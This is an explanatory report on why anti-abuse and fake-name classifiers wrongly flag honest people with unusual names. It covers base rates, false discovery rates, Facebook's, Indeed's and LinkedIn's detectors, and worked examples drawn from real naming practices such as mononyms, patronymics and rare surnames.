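# False positives on unusual names and gender presentations in anti-abuse classifiers

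## What does it mean for an anti-abuse classifier to misfire?

An anti-abuse classifier is software that scores a person, an account, a document or a message for the likelihood of fraud, fakery or misuse. It misfires when it marks an honest case as suspect. Social networks use these classifiers to find fake profiles, job sites to find automated applications, and public agencies to find false identities. In February 2015, Facebook locked out Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota woman who had used the site since 2007, because it took her name for a false one (Bogado 2015, *Native Americans Say Facebook Is Accusing Them of Using Fake Names*). According to Colorlines' *How White Separatists Disable Native American Facebook Accounts*, she sent in a photo ID, a library card and a piece of mail, but her account still stayed suspended for nearly a week. The article presented the case as the work of hostile users,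 so software may not have triggered the suspension.

Operators rely on these systems because the volume of accounts is far beyond what human reviewers could read. Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 12 million a day. The total varies widely (it was 687 million in the second quarter of 2025), and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* leaves out the millions of sign-up attempts that the company blocks every day. The report also counts personal profiles made for businesses or pets as fake, so "fake" covers more than "fraudulent" does.

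Meta added that its automated systems had found 99.9% of those accounts before any user reported them. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because an honest person whom the software wrongly removed counts towards it the same way as a bot.

### From a score to a locked account

The inputs to the score vary widely. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system that computes more than 20,000 features for each account. The engineers left out the account's own attributes and used its surroundings, such as the average age of its friends or the other accounts that share its internet address. They did this partly because of a failed experiment with an earlier spam model, which had used whether a user posted links as one of its features. Spammers post links far more often than other people do, so this feature came to dominate the model, which then classed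 almost everybody who posted a link as abusive. A feature such as posting links can be a good sign of abuse on average and still be common among honest people.

*Defending Job Platforms from Non-Genuine Applications Using Layered Detection and Anomaly Modeling* (Gangula, Alluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses only six inputs. It runs at Indeed, a job site that handles tens of millions of applications a week. The inputs are whether clicks come from an ordinary browser, whether the visitor touched a button that humans can't see, a risk score from Google, the number of applications in the past minute, the number in the past hour, and how many seconds the applicant takes to reach the preview page.

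Whatever its inputs, the classifier outputs a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged as suspicious. The job site Indeed uses two thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. About 96% of sessions fall below the lower one and pass freely. About 3% fall between the two, and Indeed logs them but lets them through, so these applicants never learn that the classifier flagged them. The remaining sessions, under 1%, meet an obstacle. LinkedIn has described a similar system for new sign-ups, as quoted by Social Media Today. Sign-ups with low scores are let in, those with medium scores face a challenge, and those with high scores are denied an account.

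A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer accounts but misses more abuse. When Xu and colleagues tested their system on a random sample of all Facebook accounts, it caught 98.1% of the abuse at a threshold where 95% of flagged accounts were truly abusive, and 95.5% at a stricter threshold where 99% were. On the hard cases, accounts that had already got past Facebook's earlier defences, the system caught only half of the abuse when the threshold was set so that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive.

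The harm of a wrong flag depends heavily on what the operator does next. At Indeed, the applicants rated riskiest must solve a CAPTCHA (an "I'm not a robot" test) within 90 seconds, or the site drops their application. Repeat offenders and applicants with the most extreme scores (the top 0.1%) may also face an email check or a waiting period of up to 24 hours. Gangula and colleagues put the share of legitimate applications that people abandon because of these measures at under 0.12%, which could still mean up to 12,000 lost applications in every ten million. People who use screen readers skip the CAPTCHA and go straight to the email check, presumably because an honest blind applicant might fail a visual test.

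Facebook's engineers have argued for putting obstacles, such as a phone or ID check, in front of flagged accounts rather than removing them outright. According to Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, a detector with 99% precision (one that is right about 99 of every 100 accounts it flags) would still misidentify hundreds of thousands of people every day on a platform with billions of users. Those people can regain access by passing a check, but if they are suspended they have to appeal, and the value of an appeal depends on who or what reviews it. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that people who lost Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI.

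### Rules, labelled abuse and outliers

Engineers build these classifiers in three main ways, and large platforms usually combine them.

The oldest method of detecting abuse is the hand-written rule. Xu and colleagues give examples from Facebook, such as flagging users who send friend requests too quickly or share links to known phishing sites. Rules are easy to test, and a critic can read one and work out whom it will flag. For example, the friend-request rule could flag a new user who adds a whole guest list the morning after a wedding. The weakness of rules is that they respond to past attacks. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook uses machine learning to detect fake accounts* describes the company using hand-coded rules alongside machine learning to stop fake accounts before they become active.

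Another approach is to train a classifier on accounts that someone has already judged abusive or benign. The software finds the combinations of features that best separate the two groups, so its accuracy depends on those labels. For the system that Xu and colleagues describe, Facebook's specialists labelled 240,000 accounts by hand, far too few for 20,000 features. The engineers therefore added more than 30 million approximate labels from user reports, known attacks and, for over half of the abusive ones, existing rules. Human reviewers checked a sample of these and found that between 90% and 95% were right. The classifier could learn from the wrong ones, including those produced by a bad rule or a malicious report. To limit the damage, the engineers used the hand-labelled accounts in a second round of training.

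An outlier detector flags whatever is unlike most of the data, so it needs no labels. In a talk summarised by Facebook (2019), LinkedIn's Grace Tang and James Verbus gave the usual reasons for wanting a method like this: abusers change their behaviour quickly, reliable labels are hard to get, and a single fake account often shows almost no sign of being fake before somebody uses it.

Indeed's detector, an Isolation Forest, is of this type. The software picks one of the six inputs at random, picks a random cut-off, and splits the sessions into those above and those below. It repeats this on each group until every session is on its own. An unusual session takes fewer splits to isolate than one that resembles thousands of others. The software builds 200 such trees of random splits, averages the number of splits each session needed, and gives higher scores to sessions with lower averages.

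Nothing in this procedure refers to abuse. The engineers set the software in advance to expect 2% of sessions to be outliers, and in their benchmark it flagged 2.00%. An outlier detector with that setting will flag 2% of sessions even on a day when every user is honest. The link between "odd" and "abusive" is an assumption built into the field's definition of an outlier. *Fair Outlier Detection* (P and Abraham, 2020) cites the classic description of outliers as observations that "deviate so much from other observations as to arouse suspicion". The assumption is fairly good for Indeed's inputs, since few people apply for forty jobs in a minute, but it may hold less well for a name or a face.

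### How many of the flagged people are honest?

A false positive is a legitimate case that the classifier flags. Two common ways of turning a count of false positives into a rate can give very different impressions of the same system.

Suppose a site has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are fake. This 1% is the base rate, the share of abusive cases among all the cases the classifier examines. If the classifier catches 80% of the fake accounts and flags 2% of the real ones, it flags 8,000 of the 10,000 fake accounts and 19,800 of the 990,000 real ones.

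The false positive rate is the share of all legitimate cases that the classifier flags, here 2%. The false discovery rate is the share of all flagged cases that are legitimate, here 19,800 out of 27,800, or 71%. An operator can therefore truthfully report that the system leaves 98% of legitimate users alone, even though most of the users it flags are legitimate.

The gap comes from the base rate. Write b for the base rate, t for the share of fakes caught and f for the false positive rate. Then

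false discovery rate = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + tb]

As b shrinks, the honest people swamp the fakes, even though the classifier itself has not changed. With the same 80% and 2% as before:

| Base rate | Fakes flagged | Real accounts flagged | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 19,980 | 96% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 19,800 | 71% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 19,000 | 32% |

The bottom row is close to Facebook's situation if Meta's own numbers are right. Its *Report March 2026* (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 5% of the people active on Facebook each day in the last quarter of 2025. At a base rate of 1%, an operator who wanted at most one in twenty flagged accounts to be real could wrongly flag only about 420 of the 990,000 real accounts. That is a false positive rate of 0.04%, about fifty times lower than the 2% in the example.

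This is why engineers who work on rare abuse tend to distrust measures that leave out the base rate. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of their system on one popular measure of this kind, the area under the curve (where 1 is perfect), and got nearly equal scores of 0.89 and 0.90. But with the threshold set so that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive, one version caught 22% of the abuse and the other caught 50%.

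Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that about one in ten of the items the company removed had broken no rule, and that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in every thousand items people posted. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the first is a false discovery rate and the second is very nearly a false positive rate. By the middle of 2026, around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are averages over all kinds of content and cannot be applied to decisions about accounts.

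Among these sources, the best evidence on accounts comes from Xu and colleagues, whose human reviewers agreed with at least 97% of the system's flags throughout a month of live use. That is a good result, but the system has led Facebook to deactivate hundreds of millions of accounts. If 2% of 200 million deactivations were mistakes, Facebook would have deactivated four million real accounts.

Published rates also depend on what the engineers counted. Gangula and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" of 3% for Indeed's outlier detector, against 5.16% for hand-written rules. The number appears to be the share of flagged sessions that later led to a positive hiring outcome, which would make it a false discovery rate. It would also be an underestimate, because most honest applicants do not get the job. A flagged honest applicant whom the employer rejected and who never complained to Indeed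 would not count as an error.

### Rare people and minorities

In practice, the 2% false positive rate need not be the same for everyone. A rare legitimate category is a small group of honest people who differ from most people in a feature the classifier uses, such as the form of their name. Suppose 2,000 of the 990,000 real account holders belong to such a category, and the classifier flags 40% of them, or 800 people. The overall false positive rate can still be exactly 2%, and the operator's dashboard would look the same as before, because the other 19,000 errors are spread over 988,000 people, a rate of 1.9%.

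The term "rare legitimate category" overlaps with "social minority" but differs in meaning. In *FAIROD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) distinguish statistical minorities, the unusual cases in the data that an outlier detector looks for, from societal minorities, the groups that society marks out by race, ethnicity, sex or age. They argue that when membership of a societal minority is unrelated to fraud, a detector that confuses the two will flag the group's members too often and treat them unjustly.

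A person can be statistically rare without belonging to a social minority, and vice versa. A man from the majority population may have a first name his parents invented, but that doesn't make him a member of a social minority. A Lakota woman called Sarah Miller does belong to one, but nothing about her name would trigger a name filter. Lone Hill was in both groups, and a filter could have detected the rarity of her name, but not her ancestry as such.

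Rarity also depends on the dataset, so women can be scarce in one even though they are about half of humanity. P and Abraham consider a dataset that is 75% male, as the records of a police force or an engineering college might be. If the detector's similarity measure tends to place men near men and women near women, a woman's nearest neighbours will be more mixed and scattered than a man's, and she will get a higher outlier score than an equally unusual man.

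A small minority may also escape being flagged. P and Abraham point out that if the group's records sit close together in the data, each member has plenty of near neighbours, and a detector that compares each record with its nearest neighbours may pass over the whole group. The risk to a small group therefore depends partly on how much its members resemble one another in the features that the engineers chose to record.

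## How varied are real human names?

Many web forms ask for a first name and a last name in Latin letters. This works for someone called Sarah Miller, who has one given name, one surname inherited from a parent and no letters outside A to Z, but it works badly for much of the world. According to the guide to personal names by W3C, which sets web standards, most people outside the English-speaking world don't use the Latin alphabet, and most of those who use it need accents or letters that English lacks.

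McKenzie (2010), a programmer working in Japan, listed 40 assumptions about names that programmers build into their systems, each false for somebody. The first is that people have exactly one canonical full name, and the last is that people have names. McKenzie would accept any of six "full" names for himself, but many systems accept none of them. The list became famous among programmers but had little effect. In a 2018 follow-up, *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names*, the software company Shine Solutions complained that online forms still rejected anyone who left the first or last name blank.

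### Names that break the form

Most of the examples in this table come from W3C's guide.

| Practice | Example | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mononym (a full name of one word) | Suharto, a former president of Indonesia | Everyone has a surname |
| Initials before the given name | V. S. Achuthanandan of Kerala, whose initials stand for a family name and the father's name | The surname comes last |
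| Patronymic | Björk Guðmundsdóttir of Iceland, daughter of Guðmundur Gunnarsson | Parents and children share a surname |
| One-letter surname | A voter in North Carolina with the surname Y | A single letter is an initial |
| Several surnames | María José Carreño Quiñones | The last word is the main surname |
| Ordinary words | The Lakota surname Lone Hill | Dictionary words are not names |
| Two scripts | 小林康宏, in Latin letters Yasuhiro Kobayashi | A name has one spelling |
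| Marriage | A woman with the surnames Padilla Falto, who became Padilla de Pérez | A wife keeps her surname or takes her husband's |
| Migration and contact | Yao Ming, who may write "Fred Yao Ming" for foreigners | Every document shows the same given name |
| Transition | The actor Elliot Page, who took a new first name in 2020 | First names last for life |
| Stage use | Stefani Germanotta, who performs as Lady Gaga | The name in use resembles the legal one |

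W3C reports that large numbers of people in Indonesia, Malaysia and parts of southern India have only a given name. Many Afghans also have no surname. Neither did U Thant, the Burmese UN secretary-general, since "U" is a title. Tamil names often put the father's name or initial first. The chess champion Viswanathan Anand's own name is Anand, so an automated greeting that uses the first word of his full name would call him by his father's name.

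Most of the rules are right most of the time, which is presumably why programmers keep writing them. A single letter in the surname box is usually an initial. A clerk or a database may have shortened the name of the voter called Y, who appears in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026). But W3C states that one-letter names exist, and it recommends that forms warn users about a possible initial but still accept the entry.

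Requiring a family name can also make an honest person's record look fake. W3C describes users without a family name typing "." or "Mr." into the required field to get past the form. A later fraud check then treats that entry as the person's surname.

The rule against ordinary words is odd because Miller, Brown and Rivers are ordinary words too. *Demographic Aspects of Surnames from Census 2000*, by Word, Coleman and colleagues, reports that 33,962 Americans had the surname Bird in 2000. A filter that rejected the surname Bird would soon draw enough complaints for somebody to fix it. Far fewer people are named Lone Hill, so a filter is more likely to keep treating that surname as two ordinary words.

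### The long tail

For the US Census Bureau, Word and colleagues tabulated the surnames of almost 270 million people and found 6.2 million different ones. Grouped by how many people share each surname, their counts come out like this:

| People who share the surname | Number of surnames | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 3,287 | 55.0% |
| 100 to 9,999 | 148,384 | 34.7% |
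| 2 to 99 | 2,055,778 | 8.7% |
| 1 | 4,040,966 | 1.5% |

A quarter of the population had one of just 275 surnames, but 27.6 million people (10.2%) had a surname that fewer than 100 people shared.

The proportion has hardly changed since. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) reports that 162,254 surnames were each held by at least about 100 people in 2010, and that together they covered 90% of the population. The Census Bureau's latest tables, released in April 2026, list 156,620 surnames from the 2020 Census. Dasanaike and Imai calculate that these cover 90.2% of the population. The other 32.6 million people probably include some whose census form had no usable name.

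Word and colleagues suspect that many of the four million one-person surnames in the table's bottom row are errors, made when people wrote their full name in the surname box or the scanning software misread a letter. European lists suggest that many real surnames nevertheless have very few bearers. Ons Erfdeel, a Dutch-language cultural magazine, calculated that 53% of the surnames in Belgium in 1997 had three bearers or fewer. Some rare surnames were variant spellings, such as Dolleslaegers, which had eight bearers, compared with 156 for the more usual Olieslagers. Florence has 66,353 surnames among 375,371 residents, or fewer than six residents for each surname, according to city data in the technical report *Animarium* (2026).

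First names have a tail as well, and in some places it is growing. The number of different names that Dutch parents gave to boys rose from 2,555 in 1920 to 8,885 in 2020, although the number of births was roughly the same, as Neerlandistiek's *een wonderbaarlijke voorspelbaarheid* (2023) found. The increase came from rare names. An earlier article on the same Dutch-studies site, Neerlandistiek's *Voornamendrift (3)* (2018), describes the shape of the tail among Dutch men with a simple formula:

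n(f) = n(1) / f^α

Here n(f) is the number of first names that exactly f men have, and α is a positive constant. Since n(f) shrinks as f grows, more names belong to exactly one man than to any other number of men.

In the United States, 16% of men have one of the ten most common male first names, while a little under 8% of women have one of the ten most common female first names, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). A filter that treats uncommon first names as a sign of abuse may therefore flag more women than men, though these figures cover the most common names rather than the rare ones the filter would flag.

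### "Have we seen this name before?"

If a site flagged every account whose surname is missing from the Census table, it would wrongly flag about 10% of honest Americans. Suppose 5% of accounts are fake and all of them use unlisted surnames, which is the best case for the filter. About 65% of the flagged accounts would still belong to honest people. In practice the filter would do worse, because people making fake accounts can choose common surnames such as Smith.

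Checking first names as well as surnames flags more people. Dasanaike and Imai looked up two million voters from Florida and North Carolina in the Census tables. About 12% had an unlisted surname, and nearly 5% of the rest had an unlisted first name. A filter that required both names to be listed would flag about one voter in six.

A longer list of known names reduces how often a platform encounters unknown ones, but only slowly. *Power-law Distribution of Family Names in Japanese Societies* examined telephone directories from five regions and found that the number of different surnames grows roughly as the number of people to the power 0.65. The chance that the next person has a new surname therefore falls roughly as the number of people to the power −0.35. A platform that builds its list from ten times as many people will still encounter unknown surnames about 45% as often as before.

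A list of every surname in the 2000 Census file would still fail to recognise about 1.5% of further people from the same population, or one in 67. This figure comes from a standard estimate, devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, that divides the number of names seen only once by the number of people seen. Many of the names seen once are scanning errors or misplaced first names, but a platform's data will also contain errors, and the filter can't distinguish a typo from an unusual surname.

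The counts in Dasanaike and Imai's table imply that about 30% of Hispanic voters in the two states had an unlisted surname, compared with 19% of Asian voters, 10% of white voters and 8% of Black voters. Their introduction gives only 10 to 12% for Hispanic voters, which doesn't match the table. White voters still made up about half of the voters with an unlisted surname because they are so numerous.

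The Hispanic figure is surprising because Hispanic surnames are unusually concentrated. The ten most common surnames in each group cover 14.2% of Hispanic Americans and 4.4% of white Americans, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The most likely explanation is double surnames. Lopez and Garcia are very common, but Lopez-Garcia is much rarer, and all three Hispanic examples in Dasanaike and Imai have hyphenated surnames. Formatting may add to the problem. In 2000 the Census Bureau deleted hyphens and stored Lopez-Garcia as LOPEZGARCIA, so a lookup that keeps the hyphen would miss the name even if it were on the list.

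A name's rarity also depends on who else is in the data. Zhang is one of the most common surnames in China, but in the 2000 US Census it had 33,202 bearers, slightly fewer than Bird. The Washington Times (2026) reported that it had 122,000 by 2020, after growing by 74% in ten years. A list of familiar names from 2000 would make Zhang look much rarer than it is today. Ons Erfdeel reported the same effect in Belgium, where many of the rarest surnames belonged to foreigners and were in no danger of dying out in their home countries. Data from a platform whose early users were mostly American or European will also make names that are common elsewhere look rare, and commercial name lists may not correct this. *Simulating Name-like Vectors for Testing Large-scale Entity Resolution* (2020) found that three large surname collections, including one of 250,000 names from the genealogy company Ancestry.com,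 were all skewed towards English, Welsh, Irish and Scottish names.

Immigration can quickly add many rare surnames to a country. South Korea had 286 surnames in its 2000 census, according to The Korea Times (2011). By November 2015 it had 5,582, and The Korea Times (2016) reported that 4,075 of these had no Chinese characters and belonged mostly to naturalised citizens. The two censuses may have counted surnames differently, so the true rise could be smaller.

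An unlisted name need not count against anyone. Researchers who study racial disparities often estimate people's race by looking up their surname in the Census table and combining the result with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. If the surname is missing, the usual method treats that as no information and relies on the neighbourhood alone. But Dasanaike and Imai found that, for Asian and Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames, this method was barely more accurate than a baseline that ignores both names and places. Name lists used as strict filters are cruder. They class everyone whose name is missing as outside the group, as Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) point out in *ℓBISG*.

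Rare surnames carry information for software that uses their spelling. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google language model, predicted race as accurately for people with unlisted surnames as for everyone else. So most of these names can't be random strings, even though a lookup table treats them that way.

### Names that official records have already changed

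An honest person's documents may show several versions of their name, partly because some forms require both a given name and a surname. When a traveller's passport has a single name, a US visa lists it as the surname and gives "FNU", for "first name unknown", as the given name. Other agencies may copy this, so an Indonesian with only one name can end up with a driving licence that lists their first name as "Fnu".

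Converting a name to Latin letters can split one name into two or merge several into one. W3C gives the example of the Japanese surname 東海林, which some families pronounce Tōkairin and others Shōji, so a clerk who guesses wrong records a different surname. The surnames 庄司, 庄子 and 小路 can also become Shōji, so people with four different surnames in Japan may share one abroad.

Systems also cut names short or reject their punctuation. The US Social Security Administration used to publish surname counts that kept only the first six letters, so MARTIN could be Martin, Martini or Martinez, as Word and colleagues note. W3C warns that a four-character Japanese name may need 12 bytes of storage, so a field sized for English can cut off most of it. McKenzie wrote the list of false assumptions after another programmer, John Graham-Cumming, complained that a computer had flagged "invalid characters" in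 his surname.

The Census Bureau filtered its own reference tables in a similar way. For the 2000 edition, Word and colleagues kept only people with at least two letters in both their first and last names, which excluded anyone with a one-letter name such as Y. They compared the remaining names with Social Security records and dropped entries that looked like placeholders, such as "Baby Miller". They also removed every John Doe and Jane Doe, because implausibly many people surnamed Doe had one of those first names, but they kept Elmer Fudd and Mickey Mouse. These were reasonable choices for a statistical table, but a company that uses the table as a list of genuine names will inherit the exclusions.

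Better software can prevent some of this. The Unicode Consortium (2023), which maintains the standard for digital text, has published formats that help programs display names according to local custom. But these formats work on names already divided into parts, and systems often guess how to divide them. Cowan (2011), commenting on a draft of W3C's guide, called automatic name parsing "very error-prone", since a program can't tell from three words alone which are given names and which are surnames.

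María José Carreño Quiñones could easily run into all of these problems at once. Her passport might show her full name, an airline might drop the accents and join her given names as MARIAJOSE, and an American bank might treat Quiñones as her only surname and Carreño as a middle name. If she then opens an account as María Carreño, the name she uses every day, that name won't exactly match any of the three records.

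## How does a fake-name detector score a name?

*Using Naive Bayes to Detect Spammy Names in Social Networks* (Freeman, 2013) describes a LinkedIn detector that scores the letters inside a name, so it can rate a name that appears nowhere in its data. Comparing whole names would have worked badly, because more than a third of LinkedIn's accounts in 2013 had a name that no other account shared, and the detector would have had to treat all of them alike.

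This detector is no longer current, and LinkedIn has since published very different methods, but it is still the best-documented example of its kind because Freeman reported the formulas, the data and many of the mistakes. LinkedIn wanted a method that worked at sign-up, before an account had any connections or activity to judge. It was meant to catch spammers' bots and people who typed "asdf", a phone number or a job title into the name boxes.

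### From letters to a score

The software cuts each name into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. With n = 3, David gives Dav, avi and vid. Freeman also added a mark at the start and end of every name, written here as ^ and $, which gives ^Da and id$ as well. The marks help because position matters. In LinkedIn's data, names that began with "zz" were 13 times as likely to be spam as names with "zz" anywhere. The software counts n-grams separately for first names and surnames.

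For each n-gram, the software works out how frequent it is among good accounts (θ_good) and among spam accounts (θ_spam). The method, Naive Bayes, then adds up the logarithms of the ratios:

R = sum of log(θ_good / θ_spam) over all the n-grams in the name

A positive R means that the spelling is more typical of good accounts. The software combines R with the prior odds, which are the odds that an account is good before anyone looks at the name:

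score = odds × e^R / (1 + odds × e^R)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means a good account, so LinkedIn flags names that score below a cutoff.

The method is "naive" because it treats every n-gram as independent evidence, even though neighboring n-grams such as Dav and avi share two letters. One odd letter in the middle of a name affects three 3-grams, so the software counts it three times. Freeman knew this but used the method because it can rank names well even when the score is a poor estimate of probability.

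Freeman tested a full version with 5-grams and a light version with 3-grams, which needed less than a tenth of the memory. A very short surname such as Ng, which has only four characters including the marks, contains no 5-grams. Unless LinkedIn handled short surnames separately, the full version would have to score the person by their first name.

### What a rare spelling costs

Many n-grams occur in only one of the two groups. If the software took this literally, a single such n-gram would force the score to exactly 0 or 1. The usual remedy, called smoothing, is to pretend that every n-gram occurred slightly more often than it did. Freeman tried several amounts and found that 0.1 worked best:

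θ = (count in the group + 0.1) / (all n-grams in the group + 0.1 × number of distinct n-grams)

An n-gram found only in good accounts can still count as evidence of spam. Suppose a site's good accounts contain 1,000,000 n-grams and its spam accounts contain 20,000, with 1,000 distinct n-grams between them. One n-gram occurs twice among the good accounts and never among the spam accounts. With 0.1 added to the count of each distinct n-gram, its frequency is 2.1 / 1,000,100 among good accounts, or about 2 per million, and 0.1 / 20,100 among spam accounts, or about 5 per million. The detector therefore treats the n-gram as 2.4 times as frequent in spam accounts as in good ones.

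This happens because the imaginary tenth of an occurrence is a larger share of the small group than two real people are of the large one. The n-gram would need to occur about five times among good accounts to stop counting against people. Freeman dropped n-grams that occurred only once, so an n-gram with two occurrences is among the rarest in the table.

Labeling mistakes do much more damage. If the site wrongly suspends one more person whose name contains the n-gram, the n-gram favors spam by 26 to 1. About 55 honest people would need to have names containing it to cancel out that one mistake.

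This could affect somebody called Björk on a site with few Icelandic members. In an invented example, the site has two honest members called Björk and has wrongly suspended a woman called Hjördís, whose name also contains "jör".

| 3-gram | Count in good accounts | Count in spam accounts | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ^Bj | 40 | 0 | good, 8.1 to 1 |
| Bjö | 2 | 0 | spam, 2.4 to 1 |
| jör | 2 | 1 | spam, 26 to 1 |
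| örk | 2 | 0 | spam, 2.4 to 1 |
| rk$ | 1,500 | 20 | good, 1.5 to 1 |

Multiplied together, these make the name Björk lean towards spam by 12 to 1. Without the mistake about Hjördís, the result would be almost neutral, at 1.1 to 1.

A third Björk who signs up may still get through, because most accounts are good. If 2% of accounts are spam, the prior odds are 49 to 1 that her account is good, and her first name alone gives a score of 0.80. If her surname scores equally badly, the combined score drops to 0.25, and LinkedIn would flag her at a cutoff of 0.67, one of those Freeman considered for the light version.

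Freeman didn't publish the n-gram counts for each group, so the real effects may have been larger or smaller than in this example. The effects grow as spam gets rarer in the training data, and Freeman described spam accounts at LinkedIn as very rare.

The full version partly avoids the problem. If an n-gram never occurs in one of the groups, the software estimates its frequency there from the shorter n-grams inside it. With the table's data, it would estimate the frequency of "Bjö" in spam from "Bj" and "jö", which would change the 2.4 to 1 ratio. The 26 to 1 ratio would remain, because "jör" occurs in both groups.

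### Unseen n-grams

Some names contain n-grams that don't occur in the training data. Freeman expected these to come mostly from spammers, and they did. In a validation set of 97,611 accounts, about half of them spam, between 76% and 87% of the unseen n-grams came from spam accounts, depending on the length of the n-gram.

Freeman first ignored n-grams that were absent from the training data, then tried counting them as evidence. The light version gives all unseen n-grams of the same length the same weight, which it estimates by splitting the training data randomly in half and using the n-grams that occur in only one half. The full version first falls back on shorter n-grams, and uses a fixed weight only for single characters that are absent from the training data.

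In the full version, one unseen character can greatly affect a score. The character appears in up to five overlapping 5-grams, which the software breaks into shorter and shorter pieces, and Freeman noted that its weight can enter the calculation 16 times. If that weight favoured spam by only 3 to 1, using it 16 times would count against the name by 43 million to 1. This could happen to a real person whose name includes a rare Chinese character.

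The finding that about 80% of unseen n-grams came from spammers depends on the dataset, which was half spam. An unseen n-gram was therefore four times as likely in a spam account as in a good one. If only 1% of accounts were spam, there would be about 4 unseen n-grams from spam accounts for every 99 from good ones, so 96% would belong to real people. At the 5% rate that Meta (2026) estimates for Facebook, 83% would still belong to real people.

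The prior odds in the formula are meant to offset this, and they do for a single unseen n-gram, but several can outweigh them. Suppose a long name has two unfamiliar letters, far enough apart to affect six different 3-grams. If each 3-gram favours spam by 4 to 1, the software multiplies these odds and gets 4,096 to 1. That outweighs prior odds of 99 to 1, and the score falls to about 0.02 unless the rest of the name offsets it.

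### How well it worked

Freeman trained the detector on roughly 60 million LinkedIn accounts, labeling them good if they were in good standing on 14 June 2013 and spam if LinkedIn's security team had flagged them as fake or abusive before that date. The labels therefore recorded LinkedIn's earlier decisions. Read literally, the spam definition would include people whom LinkedIn had flagged by mistake and later reinstated. Some of the flags presumably came from LinkedIn's older name rules and included those rules' mistakes.

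The test set had 97,965 other accounts, again about half of them spam.

| | Full version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Spam accounts scoring below 0.05 | 33% | 26% |
| Good accounts scoring below 0.05 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Spam accounts scoring above 0.95 | 40% | 53% |
| Good accounts scoring above 0.95 | 91% | 93% |

An area under the curve of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen good account scores higher than a randomly chosen spam account about 85% of the time.

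As the fourth row shows, the full version missed 40% of the spam accounts and the light one missed 53%, mostly because many spammers use ordinary names. Freeman checked 100 spam accounts that had scored well and judged that only seven had a spammy name. A detector that uses only names could not be expected to catch the other 93.

The ordinary names in the spam group also make the scoring lopsided. An n-gram like "Dav" occurs in plenty of spam accounts, so it counts only slightly in a name's favor, whereas "XXX" hardly ever occurs in good accounts and counts heavily against a name. Freeman concluded that one spammy n-gram outweighs any number of good ones. This is an exaggeration, since the logarithms add up and enough good n-grams would outweigh a spammy one, but few names are that long. The lopsided scoring works well on "XXXDavid", but it also means that an honest person with one very unusual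 letter combination gets little help from the ordinary rest of their name.

The test results look better than the results on a real site would. Freeman read the 928 accounts that were labeled good but that the full version had scored at 0.05 or less, and found that 552 of them (59%) had spammy names that LinkedIn had missed. This leaves 376 mistakes among about 17,100 low-scoring accounts, or 2%. On a site where 1% of accounts are labeled spam, the same error rates would produce about 22,000 flags per million accounts, and about 7,600 of those (roughly a third) would be mistakes.

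Even the corrected figure depends on a reviewer's ability to recognise a real name by reading it. A reviewer unfamiliar with a naming practice could easily have counted an honest person among the 552.

### The honest people it flagged

Freeman found four patterns among the 376 mistakes and suggested a repair for each, but did not test the repairs.

Some people had entered their name in two scripts, such as Chinese characters followed by a Latin transliteration. LinkedIn allowed profiles in several languages, but many members may not have known this, or may have wanted both versions to show at once. Freeman suggested splitting these names by language and scoring each part separately. This should work if both scripts are common on the site, but it would help less if few other members use one of them.

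Others had entered their first name and surname in the wrong boxes. Because the software keeps separate counts for the two boxes, an ordinary name can look strange when it is reversed. The suggested fix is to score the name in both orders. Freeman warned that this could lose some of the benefit of separate counts, so engineers would have to find the right balance by experiment.

A third group had decorated their names with accents or symbols, for example writing David as "∂åν1δ". Freeman guessed that they wanted a real profile that was hard to search for. Converting the characters to plain letters before scoring would clear these users and might also help people whose names have genuine accents, since Björk would become Bjork. However, a spammer's disguised name would pass too.

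The last group had added a degree, a professional qualification or a military rank to their names. A list of accepted titles would help, but Freeman preferred to give people a separate box for them. The separate box is the only one of the four fixes that changes the form instead of the classifier.

None of these helps someone with a rare name who fills in the form correctly and in one script. Freeman didn't say how many of the 376 were like that, and didn't break the errors down by language or country. The form also required text in both name boxes, so people with a mononym had to type filler into the second, which was unlikely to score well as a surname.

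LinkedIn later used a more general fix on a different filter, which looked for inappropriate content in profiles. According to VentureBeat, the company's original list of banned words worked poorly for words whose meaning depends on context, such as "escort", which can refer to prostitution or to a security escort. When LinkedIn replaced the list with a neural network, its engineers identified the words that caused the most false positives and added innocent profiles containing them to the training data. The same could be done for names. In the invented example above, it would mean finding about 55 honest people with "jör" in their names, and a site with few Icelandic members may not have that many.

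### What the 3.3% measures

In May 2013, LinkedIn ran the light version every day on new accounts, alongside its old rules. It had retired the old rules by mid-June. By early July, it had removed the spam label from 3.3% of the accounts that the light version had flagged and 7.0% of those that the old rules had flagged.

Freeman calls these figures false positive rates, but they are shares of flagged accounts, so they are false discovery rates. The 3.3% also counts only mistakes that LinkedIn noticed and corrected within about two months. Somebody who found their new account blocked and gave up would count as a correctly identified spammer. If only one in five of the wrongly flagged people had the label removed, the actual false discovery rate would be about 16%. The comparison with the old rules is more reliable than either figure alone if people flagged by the two systems were equally likely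 to get a review.

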